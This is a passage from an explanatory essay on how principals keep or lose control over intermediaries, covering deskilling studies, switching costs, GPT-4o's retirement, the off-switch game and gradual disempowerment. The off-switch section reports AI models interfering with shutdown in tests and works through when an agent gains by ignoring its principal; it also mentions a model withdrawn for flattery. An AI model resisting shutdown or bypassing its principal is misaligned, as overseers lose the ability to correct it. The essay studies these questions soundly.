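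Sharma and colleagues warn that an assistant risks disempowering a user when it substitutes its own value judgements for hers, even if it means well. The same must apply to an assistant that withholds advice because its developer thinks users should decide for themselves. If the user can't change this, the developer's goals have replaced hers, which is what the critics of approval wanted to prevent.

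This objection is weaker when approval rests on a false belief. A man who thanks Claude for confirming that his neighbours work for an intelligence agency presumably wants to know whether they do. Someone can tell him they don't without questioning his goals.

### Delayed and informed approval

A researcher who doubts a principal's approval can still leave the judgment to the principal by asking them again at a better time or when they have better information.

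The easiest change is to ask users for their ratings later. A woman who gives a thumbs up to a message Claude drafted for her ex-boyfriend is rating it before he has read it. Suppose users' approval of such messages falls from 85% to 60% after two weeks, while their approval of Claude's other answers falls only from 80% to 79%. The first ratings of the messages would then have reflected relief at having something to send more than the quality of the help. Researchers would need to compare these messages with ones that people wrote themselves, because a good message can still get a cruel reply.

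Waiting helps much less when the intermediary has changed what the principal believes or wants. Most of the users with conspiracy theories were still convinced, so later ratings might have been just as high. Those ratings would make the change look like a success, as Bob's final preferences do in Carroll and colleagues' example.

In such cases, a better test is to tell people what the intermediary did and see whether they still approve. If a wealthy traveller who asked Gemini for the cheapest flight saw the cheaper ones it left out and still chose the expensive one, her approval would be much stronger evidence that it served her. The information has to be specific, unlike the warnings in the experiments with writing assistants. It also helps to ask people what they would now choose instead of how they feel, because a traveller may be furious about a hidden commission and still want the same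 hotel.

Researchers can also ask people to choose again after a break. They could pay a random half of a service's users to stop using it for a month, then ask everyone how much money they would want to give it up for another month. If those who took the break asked for much less, habit probably explains much of the price people ask without a break. Bursztyn and colleagues' students named their prices before any break, so their answers don't show how much was due to habit. Groups of friends would have to stop together, because a student who quit TikTok while their friends stayed on it would spend the month missing out.

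The traveller's month without her assistant is simpler because it depends less on what friends do. If she loses interest in gold status, the assistant was probably sustaining that interest. If she still cares about it, the interest may have become her own, or the assistant's influence may last longer than a month.

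## Does losing the skill to do without the intermediary mean losing control?

After a month without her assistant, the traveller might also find that she no longer knows how to book a trip, which websites list the cheap airlines, or whether €240 is a reasonable fare to Lisbon. Some people would say she has lost control of her travel, however loyal the assistant is, because she has to take whatever it offers. Others would say she hired an assistant so that she could forget such things.

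Sharma and colleagues, who looked for disempowerment in conversations with Claude, mostly side with the second group. For example, they don't think someone loses power when GPS replaces their ability to navigate by the stars. They make an exception for skills that people need to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them or act on it.

### Doing, judging and saying what one wants

Deskilling means losing an ability by leaving someone or something else to exercise it. A principal can lose the ability to do the work, to judge work that someone else has done, or to say what she wants from it. People often have one of these abilities without the others. A food critic may be a bad cook, and a homeowner who knows nothing about wiring can still say where she wants the sockets.

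The other criteria depend mostly on the ability to judge. Maria, the bakery owner, has real authority over where her shops go only if she can tell a good site from a bad one. A traveller who can't recognise an inflated fare won't object to it, even if her assistant would refund the difference at once.

She can rely on a friend who flies often for this ability, but the friend can't tell her whether she would rather have a quiet room or a short walk to the conference. If she can't answer that herself, whoever answers for her is setting her goals.

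Being able to do the work oneself usually matters less than being able to replace the intermediary. Most people can't set a broken arm, but they don't lose control of their health, because they can see another doctor if the first one is bad. A principal needs to be able to do the work herself mainly when the intermediary fails and nobody else can take over.

People often learn to judge work by doing it, so they can't always safely forget how to do what they delegate. A sailor using GPS needs no skill in navigation to see that she has arrived at the wrong harbour, though she might need some to notice the rocks in time. But a patient whose doctor overlooks a growth in her colon may get no sign of it for years, so someone has to be able to judge the examination itself.

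### The operator who only has to watch

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automation can destroy the abilities it still relies on. Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who watches the system and takes over when something goes wrong. The operator therefore has to handle rare, difficult cases without the practice that routine ones used to provide.

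Suppose the operator of an automated plant has to raise the temperature in a chemical tank by hand. An experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the temperature rises smoothly to the new level. An inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. After years of watching a screen, even a once-experienced operator may do the same. If the temperature swings, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged the controls. Bainbridge points out that he needs more skill than usual when he takes over, because he only does so when something unusual is happening.

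The operator's judgment suffers too. Bainbridge argues that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop a working knowledge of a plant only by operating it and seeing what happens. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over has no time for this.

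Watching for errors is also hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to something that rarely changes. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, he has little basis for deciding which of its decisions to reject.

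Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations wouldn't have. This weakens the comparison with doctors. A patient who can't judge her doctor's work relies on other doctors who can, but their second opinions are less useful if they all learned the job with the same software.

The argument applies mainly to work that has to continue during a failure, such as flying an aircraft. If a process is simple and cheap to shut down, Bainbridge's solution is to shut it down automatically, and the operator's lost skill then matters much less.

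### Losing a skill already learned

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The system was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

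In the three months or so before the centres introduced the system, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

When the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, about three points above their unaided rate in the same months and three points below their rate before they had the AI. Chance could explain either difference. Still, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, trials comparing examinations with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit.

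The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 after it, including those with AI. The doctors may have found less because they hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. Detection rates also fell the most at the centres where they had been highest, as would be expected if those centres' autumn rates had been unusually high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani, who cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

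Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. If so, they may have lost a habit of looking carefully, which might come back within days, but nobody tested this.

In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed calling the change "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. On this view, the change is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or misleading. That is reasonable, but the study doesn't show whether the doctors got better at anything else. Replying to these and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues described their study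 as hypothesis-generating.

The detection rate measures a doctor's ability to do the work. In this job, that is almost the same as the ability to judge the AI, because a doctor who has stopped searching carefully won't see the growths the AI misses.

### Never learning the skill

Researchers can run controlled experiments with people who are still learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam on similar problems without any help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had either an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 or a guarded version that was given the correct solutions and told to offer hints instead of answers.

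The table shows the pupils' average scores as a share of full marks, adjusted for earlier grades and other differences.

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores about the same, so its restrictions prevented the harm but didn't help pupils learn more than they would have from books.

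An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the pupils' most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?" The chatbot answered this correctly only 51% of the time, but Bastani and colleagues think its errors harmed pupils less than using it as a crutch did. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought it had improved their exam performance. A principal who doesn't notice that she is losing a skill has no reason to protect it.

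Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, came closer than the maths exam did to testing whether people could judge work as opposed to doing it. (Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there.) They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI that asked them to find errors, explain what code does and answer questions about the main concepts. Shen and Tamkin regard these as skills that people need to supervise an AI that writes code. They left out questions on writing code so that syntax errors, which an AI or a web search can easily correct, would affect the scores less.

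Out of 27 points, the programmers with AI scored 4.15 lower than those without it, and they didn't finish significantly faster. The gap was largest for finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. Results also varied with how people used the assistant.

| What they used the AI for | People | Average time | Quiz score |
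|---|---|---|---|
| Writing all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Answering a few questions, then writing the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly fixing or checking their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Answering conceptual questions only | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Writing code and explaining it | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Writing code, then answering questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the AI, so the most curious ones might have learned more anyway. Still, those who had the AI write everything finished only two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked it conceptual questions, and understood much less.

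Both experiments used older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Better models make fewer errors for people to catch. But Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents, because they won't have to think about what to ask.

People who never had a skill can also depend on an intermediary for it. Shen and Tamkin describe research by Wiles and colleagues in which AI worked like an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training. They could do data science with the AI, but they lost that ability when they lost access to it. They were no worse off than before, but an employer would be making a mistake by putting them in charge of checking the AI's data science.

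It is unclear how common this is outside experiments. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that large-scale data from AI products show how people use their existing skills, but not whether they are forming new ones. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only in small groups. FutureEd reports that a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, adds to the evidence that students use AI to avoid the mental work of learning, though it doesn't settle how often they do so or how much harm it causes.

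None of these studies measured whether people become worse at saying what they want. The experiments with writing assistants are more relevant, because writers in them often reacted to a suggestion before working out their own view.

### Regulators who learn from the industry

A public body may lack the knowledge to judge an industry even if its staff have forgotten nothing. In *The Regulation and Self-Regulation of a Complex Industry* (2017), the political scientist Nolan McCarty models a legislature that decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows what different rules would do, but the agency can learn this only by watching how the firm regulates itself.

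An agency that wants to limit the risks a bank takes can work out its own measure of risk if the bank only makes ordinary loans. But if the bank trades complicated contracts, the agency may have to use the bank's measure, because it can't predict what any other rule would do. McCarty's main result is that as policy becomes more complex, outcomes move towards those the firm prefers, even without bribery or a disloyal official.

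When an agency disagrees with the firm, the firm invests less in regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will use what it learns from those efforts to impose rules the firm dislikes. A tougher regulator may therefore have less to learn from.

Dependence of this kind makes capture more likely but doesn't prove it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people often infer capture from a plausible story. Their examples include an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only what Olney expected. To show that an agency has lost control,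 one would have to find decisions it would have made differently if it had its own knowledge.

### Checks and what they cost

The most direct check is to work without the intermediary from time to time. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regularly turning the AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and keeping separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift.

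The Polish figures give a rough idea of how practising without AI would affect patients. If doctors did 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI, they would find adenomas in about 22 of those 100 patients instead of 25. But if regular practice brought their unaided rate back to 28%, they would find adenomas in three more of those patients than they would with AI. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials.

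Simulators avoid the risk to patients, but they can't reproduce unforeseen faults. Bainbridge therefore wanted simulator training to teach general strategies more than specific responses. Organisations also have to make sure that people actually practise. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite more explicit instructions.

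Blind review tests a reviewer's judgment without requiring anyone to redo all the work. She gets a mix of work by the intermediary and by other people, without knowing which is which, so her trust in the intermediary can't influence her. But the review doesn't show how many errors she missed.

A second expert can help to answer it. Suppose an insurer's reviewer and an outside expert separately check the same 500 claims that an AI system has processed. The reviewer finds 12 errors, the expert finds 15, and nine errors are on both lists. The reviewer therefore caught nine of the expert's 15, or 60%. If she catches 60% of all errors and found 12, the total is about

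12 × 15 / 9 = 20

Together they found 18 of an estimated 20 errors, so about two probably remain. This estimate is only reliable if the two of them miss errors independently. If both learned the job from the same AI system and can't see the kinds of error it makes, the estimate could still be 20 when the true number is 40.

A regulator needs independence for the same reason, but it may be hard to get because many of the people who understand a complex industry work in it. The alternative is to reduce how much expertise the regulator needs. *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), a chapter by McCarty, describes how some reformers wanted to break up large banks after the 2007 financial crisis, while others wanted to strengthen the agencies that supervised them. The Dodd-Frank reforms mostly followed the second approach. An article in ProMarket favours simplicity as the first remedy for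 capture, because industries have the most influence when regulators depend on them to understand an issue. However, simple rules will fit some firms badly.

All these checks cost money every year, while the failures they guard against may be rare. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. This training is worth paying for in an aircraft or a hospital, where a failure can kill people before anyone else can step in. The traveller can probably let her booking skills go, since she could relearn them in an evening or two. She would do better to spend five minutes writing down what she wants from a trip before she opens the assistant. If she can't say what she wants, a second expert can't tell her.

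## Is a right to dismiss the intermediary enough when leaving is costly?

The traveller could dismiss her assistant tomorrow and lose little. Some people argue that a principal who can end the relationship whenever she likes is in charge, because the intermediary acts only with her permission and whatever she puts up with is her own choice. Others reply that a right to dismiss an intermediary is no right at all if everyone who holds it would lose too much by using it. The party members Michels described were in this position, since they could vote out their leaders but had no way to replace them.

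### Revoking an agent's authority

Under American agency law, a principal can normally revoke an agent's authority at any time, even if she has promised not to, although breaking the promise may cost her money. Suppose Anna gave her estate agent the exclusive right to sell her flat for six months and loses confidence in the agent after two. She can end the agent's authority that day. She may owe damages, perhaps as much as the €4,500 commission, but a court is unlikely to make her keep an agent she doesn't trust.

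The main exception covers authority that exists to protect the person who holds it. A borrower might authorise her bank to sell her shares if she stops repaying a loan. She can't withdraw this authority while she owes the money, because it would be worthless as security if she could. But the bank would be selling the shares for its own benefit, so it is hardly her intermediary.

Revocation also may not bind people who haven't heard about it. If Maria dismisses the manager who buys flour for her bakeries and doesn't tell the mill, she may have to pay for his next order. Someone who dismisses an AI agent can have similar trouble if she forgets to cancel its access to her accounts.

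Anna's right to leave is therefore secure, but the €4,500 may still keep her from using it.

### How much worse the service can get

Suppose a bookkeeping firm handles the accounts of Maria's bakeries, and a rival offers the same service at the same price. Moving to the rival would take her staff 60 hours at €25 an hour, so her switching cost is €1,500. She expects to need a bookkeeper for another five years. If her present firm raises its fee by €200 a year, leaving would save her €1,000 and cost her €1,500, so she stays. In general, she gains by leaving only if

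*nd* > *S*

Here *n* is the number of years she expects to need the service, *d* is how much worse off she is each year with her current firm, and *S* is the switching cost. With these numbers, the firm can cost her up to €300 a year before she has a reason to leave. It could do this by charging more, working more slowly, or steering her towards a lender that pays it commission.

Even when leaving is costly, the right to leave limits what Maria can lose to about €1,500. A firm that tried to take €20,000 would lose her as a client. The threat of dismissal doesn't protect her from losses below the limit, such as €300 a year, which is an ordinary agency cost. If moving would cost €100,000, the firm could run her finances largely for its own benefit, and her right to dismiss it would hardly help her correct it.

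This limit applies only to losses Maria notices. If she doesn't know about the lender's commission, she won't leave over it even if leaving is free. The limit can also rise, since the firm accumulates more of her records each year and may choose to keep them in a format no rival can read. But a firm that wants new clients has a reason to treat existing ones well, unless it can offer new clients a better deal without extending it to the others.

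### What makes leaving expensive

Some switching costs have little to do with the quality of the service. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites a 2002 study by Chen and Hitt, which found that switching costs varied substantially among online brokers. A customer may have years of data with an intermediary, be used to its menus, or have built other systems around it. She may also be fond of it, or have no decent alternative. The students who wished TikTok didn't exist found it hard to leave mainly because their friends stayed.

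A lack of good rivals is a slightly different case. If every other bookkeeper would make mistakes that cost Maria €400 a year, she has good reason to stay. Her present firm can still use this to charge her almost €400 more, but she would be no better off elsewhere.

Portability rules make leaving easier when data is the obstacle, and they have worked most clearly for phone numbers. American businesses had to give up their toll-free numbers to change phone companies until 1993, when regulators made the numbers portable. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T's toll-free prices fell afterwards, which suggests that the company had been charging more because its customers were reluctant to leave.

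Since 2018, EU data protection law has gone further by giving people a right to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company. This right seems to have achieved less than phone number portability, and the European Commission acknowledged in 2020 that it had potential that people weren't yet using. A phone number works equally well on any network, but a file of old hotel bookings is useful only if another assistant can read it. The right also doesn't clearly cover what the old assistant inferred from the bookings, for example that the traveller sleeps badly near lifts. Wu cites Engels, who argues that customers who can't take their data with them have less bargaining power when prices or services change, but that the effect of portability on competition depends on the market.

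### Managers who are hard to dismiss

An intermediary may also be able to raise the cost of its own dismissal. Shareholders elect a company's directors, who appoint its top managers, so on paper the owners can replace everyone. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell, in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, examined 24 provisions in companies' rules and contracts and combined six of them into an entrenchment index:

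- a staggered board, for which shareholders elect only some of the directors each year, so that replacing a majority usually takes two annual meetings
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws
- a requirement for more than a simple majority to approve a merger
- a similar requirement for amending the company's charter
- a poison pill, which lets other shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a hostile bidder acquires too many
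- golden parachutes, which are large payments to managers who lose their jobs after a takeover.

Harvard Law School (2015) explains that the first four stop a majority of shareholders from getting its way, while the other two concern takeovers. All six leave the right to replace the board in place but make it slower or more expensive to use.

Bebchuk and colleagues found that between 1990 and 2003, companies with more of these provisions had lower market values, and each step up the index went with a lower value. Shares in companies with high scores also did much worse than their risk would predict. By May 2015, more than 300 studies had used the index.

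This fits the view that costly dismissal harms the principal, but the direction of cause is hard to establish. Managers of a company that is already doing badly have more reason to fear a takeover, so low value may lead to protection as well as result from it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Matters in Governance?* (2017) summarises an article that presents new evidence against the studies based on such indices and disputes that stronger shareholder rights amount to good governance. Some protection can also be reasonable, since a manager who could lose her job after one bad quarter has little reason to start a ten-year project. Shareholders who accept a staggered board for this reason deliberately give up some control.

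An unhappy shareholder can at least sell her shares in seconds. But if other investors have also noticed the poor management, the price will already have fallen, and selling won't recover her share of the loss.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Attachment is harder to measure than bookkeeping, but OpenAI unintentionally ran something like a test of it. Its model GPT-4o was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the old model. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. It then retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. The users hadn't dismissed GPT-4o, but their reactions give some idea of how hard it was for them to do without it.

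Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts during the first protest. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user, whose chatbot was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Few posts were about moving to another service. Lai suggests that users saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's system, so they didn't think they could take it elsewhere. If so, a right to export old conversations wouldn't have helped them much. But people who had already switched to a rival and were happy there had little reason to post under a protest hashtag.

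Wu collected a larger set of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that users also doubted whether the replacement was good enough. To that extent, they were complaining about a worse service rather than the trouble of switching to an equally good one.

Most users seem to have moved on from GPT-4o easily. OpenAI justified the model's final retirement partly by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure probably understates demand a little, because OpenAI had restored the model for paying users, and many others may not have been able to choose it. Still, it suggests that leaving was much harder for some users than for others, and a low average difficulty would not help the minority who were attached to the model.

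The protests also show how attachment can keep an intermediary in place against its owner's wishes. OpenAI withdrew one update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune in February that users were rebelling partly because the newer model seemed cold by comparison. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. This can happen even if the model isn't trying to survive. GPT-4o's users defended it, and it stayed in ChatGPT for six more months.

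This attachment is not always a fault in the users. People also find it painful to lose a doctor they have trusted for years, usually because the doctor treated them well. The attachment becomes a problem when it lets the intermediary, or its owner, treat users worse.

ChatGPT's users could cancel at any time, but this didn't let them keep the model they wanted. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model remained available to developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's systems. But four days later OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT, so even developers couldn't get quite the same model. Wu notes that the most recent fixed version still available dates from November 2024. Lai proposes that companies plan for such endings with archives, optional access to old models, or ways of carrying parts of a relationship over to a new model.

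### Months to replace an AI model

Companies that build AI models into their products face a more measurable version of the problem. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warns that American firms are becoming dependent on Chinese AI models that anyone can download. The committees' chairmen compare these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. That equipment was cheap and worked well, but Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

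Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that removing the models would take several years. But when the chairmen mention years and billions in their foreword, they are describing the earlier pattern with foreign technology. They say replacing AI models "can take months of work".

The food delivery company DoorDash gave the committees a more specific estimate. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it thought replacing one that was part of a larger system could take six months. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that DoorDash expected it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. How hard a model is to replace therefore seems to depend more on how much a company has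 built around it than on the model itself. But DoorDash was answering a critical investigation, so it had a reason to sound ready to leave.

These models also differ from ordinary intermediaries because the developer does not control copies that companies have already downloaded, and so cannot raise their price or make them worse. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The developers' leverage comes from future versions. The committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

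Some principals can't dismiss an intermediary because they don't know they have it. Anysphere built a model for its coding tool, Cursor, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Bot Mutiny reports that the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Until then, a customer with strong objections to Chinese AI could have used Cursor every day without knowing they had a reason to cancel. Anysphere itself seems able to leave. According to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*, it told the committees that it was considering moving away from Chinese models.

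### The off-switch game

An AI system might also be able to block its own dismissal. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, even when instructed to allow it, while others have complied. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what she wants. When it considers an action, it can take the action immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off.

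Suppose an AI agent is considering whether to rebook a traveller's trip. The change is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and switching the agent off is worth zero. If the agent acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it defers to her and she always judges correctly, she allows the good change and stops the bad one:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to the principal is better because her decision gives the agent information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it does better if it thinks the action could either help or harm the human.

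Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the change is good or bad. The value of deferring becomes

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

This falls to 2 when ε is 0.4. If she is wrong more often than that, the agent can expect to do better for her by ignoring her. This threshold depends on how confident the agent is.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring pays if her error rate is below |
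|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10ε | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10ε | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10ε | 1% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, an agent does better by deferring as long as the principal is wrong less often than the agent would be. A very confident agent therefore has reason to defer only to a principal who is almost never wrong, and a principal who has lost the skill to judge the agent's work is less likely to be that reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

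The kind of error also matters, because an agent gains from bypassing its principal only if she wrongly stops good actions. If the traveller approves everything, deferring to her has the same value as acting at once. The testers who missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would therefore have given an AI agent no reason to disable its switch. But if the traveller stopped every bad change and also more than two-thirds of the good ones, deferring to her would be worth less than 2.

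Human judgment is more reliable in the original model than in these figures, because the model's human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under its formula, someone who is wrong 40% of the time about a gain or loss of 10 would be wrong only 1.7% of the time about a gain or loss of 100. This is plausible for a car heading towards a wall, but less so for a company merger, which is important but hard to judge.

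One lesson for designers is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result when the human communicates a preference and the robot learns from it. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty also makes a machine less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the machine has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain will keep asking and get little done.

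The model also assumes that the robot has no goal except the human's, so her decision to switch it off gives it useful information. An estate agent with a secret commission has no such use for her client's decision to dismiss her, so dismissal works only as a threat. The model also covers only a single decision and assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, a robot might disable its switch, find out more and then decide.

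Even if all these assumptions held, many people would object to using ε to settle the question. An adult may refuse an operation that would help her, and her doctors must accept her refusal even if they are right more often than she is. An agent that bypasses someone with poor judgment serves her well if only results matter. But those who think she must be able to object would say the agent has taken away the protection she would need if it turned out to be wrong about her.

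### When there is nobody to dismiss

Maria can dismiss her bookkeeper and OpenAI can retire a model, but people can't dismiss an economy in a single act. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power.

People influence these systems partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and boycotting companies. Kulveit and colleagues think people also have a less visible influence that matters as much, because the systems need human work and thought to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers. If AI did most of the work, strikes would lose their force and households would have less to spend. A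 state that lived on taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

Each organisation could go back to employing people, but it would suffer if it did so alone. Suppose AI dispatchers cut a haulage firm's cost per delivery from €100 to €90, and competition brings the price down to €92. A firm that returned to human dispatchers would lose €8 on every delivery. If all the firms returned together, the price would rise and none would lose customers to the others. This resembles the students' position with TikTok, except that a firm that goes back alone may go bankrupt. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, the usual means of organising a collective response.

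In the milder version of this process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer through share ownership or government payments while they direct a shrinking part of the economy, so it might not look like a disaster. In the worse version, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems use these more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI system follow its designer's intentions wouldn't be enough.

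Critics dispute that last claim. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, doubts that people would lose control in this way if developers could make individual AI systems do what was intended at little extra cost. People could then ask capable and loyal advisers to warn them that they were losing influence and help them keep it. AI systems would also have no wealth of their own to spend against their owners' wishes.

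This is a strong reply on behalf of people who own AI systems or shares in the companies that run them, but someone who lives on her wages would depend more on votes and redistribution. Good advice also doesn't remove the competition between haulage firms, since a loyal AI adviser would correctly tell each of them not to go back alone. They would need a rule that binds them all. The EU, for example, limits how many hours a lorry driver may drive in a day, so a firm that lets its drivers rest doesn't lose business to one that doesn't. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, the longer people waited, the harder it would be to get such a rule for AI.

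## What to conclude when the criteria disagree

The five criteria often agree, since an intermediary that pursues other ends has good reason to avoid objections and make itself hard to replace. When they disagree, someone has to work out which of them matter in that case, and then decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on. For example, a five-year-old with a trust fund can't dismiss her trustee, but this hardly shows that the trustee has stopped serving her.

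### Four cases that divide the criteria

Suppose a grandmother leaves €200,000 in trust for her granddaughter Lena, who is five, and names a family friend as trustee. Lena can't judge his investments, object to them or replace him, and she didn't choose what the money is for. He may still be an excellent trustee who keeps the money safe, pays for her school trips and takes nothing for himself.

The arrangement is acceptable because other people hold the powers that Lena lacks. Her grandmother set the goals in writing, her parents can demand to see the accounts, and a court can replace the trustee. When Lena grows up, she can check the accounts herself and sue him if he enriched himself. If the trustee kept no accounts and nobody else knew about the trust, she would depend entirely on his honesty, which would be worrying even if he had never taken a cent.

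A fund manager shouldn't ignore his clients' objections the way Lena's trustee can ignore hers, even if most of them understand bonds no better than she does. The trustee didn't decide that Lena was too young to manage money, but the fund manager would be judging his clients' competence himself, and he would gain power from that judgment.

An independent central bank is designed to ignore objections. Politicians who face an election may want lower interest rates, which can raise employment quickly but push up prices later. Legislators therefore leave interest rates to officials whom ministers can't overrule or easily dismiss. If this works, voters get lower inflation because they can't stop a rate rise.

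A central bank can be independent and still accountable if it makes the individual decisions but others set its goal. In Britain, for example, the government sets the inflation target, and the governor of the Bank of England must explain any large miss in a public letter. Parliament can also change the law that makes the bank independent. A central bank that chose its own target and explained nothing would be much harder to defend.

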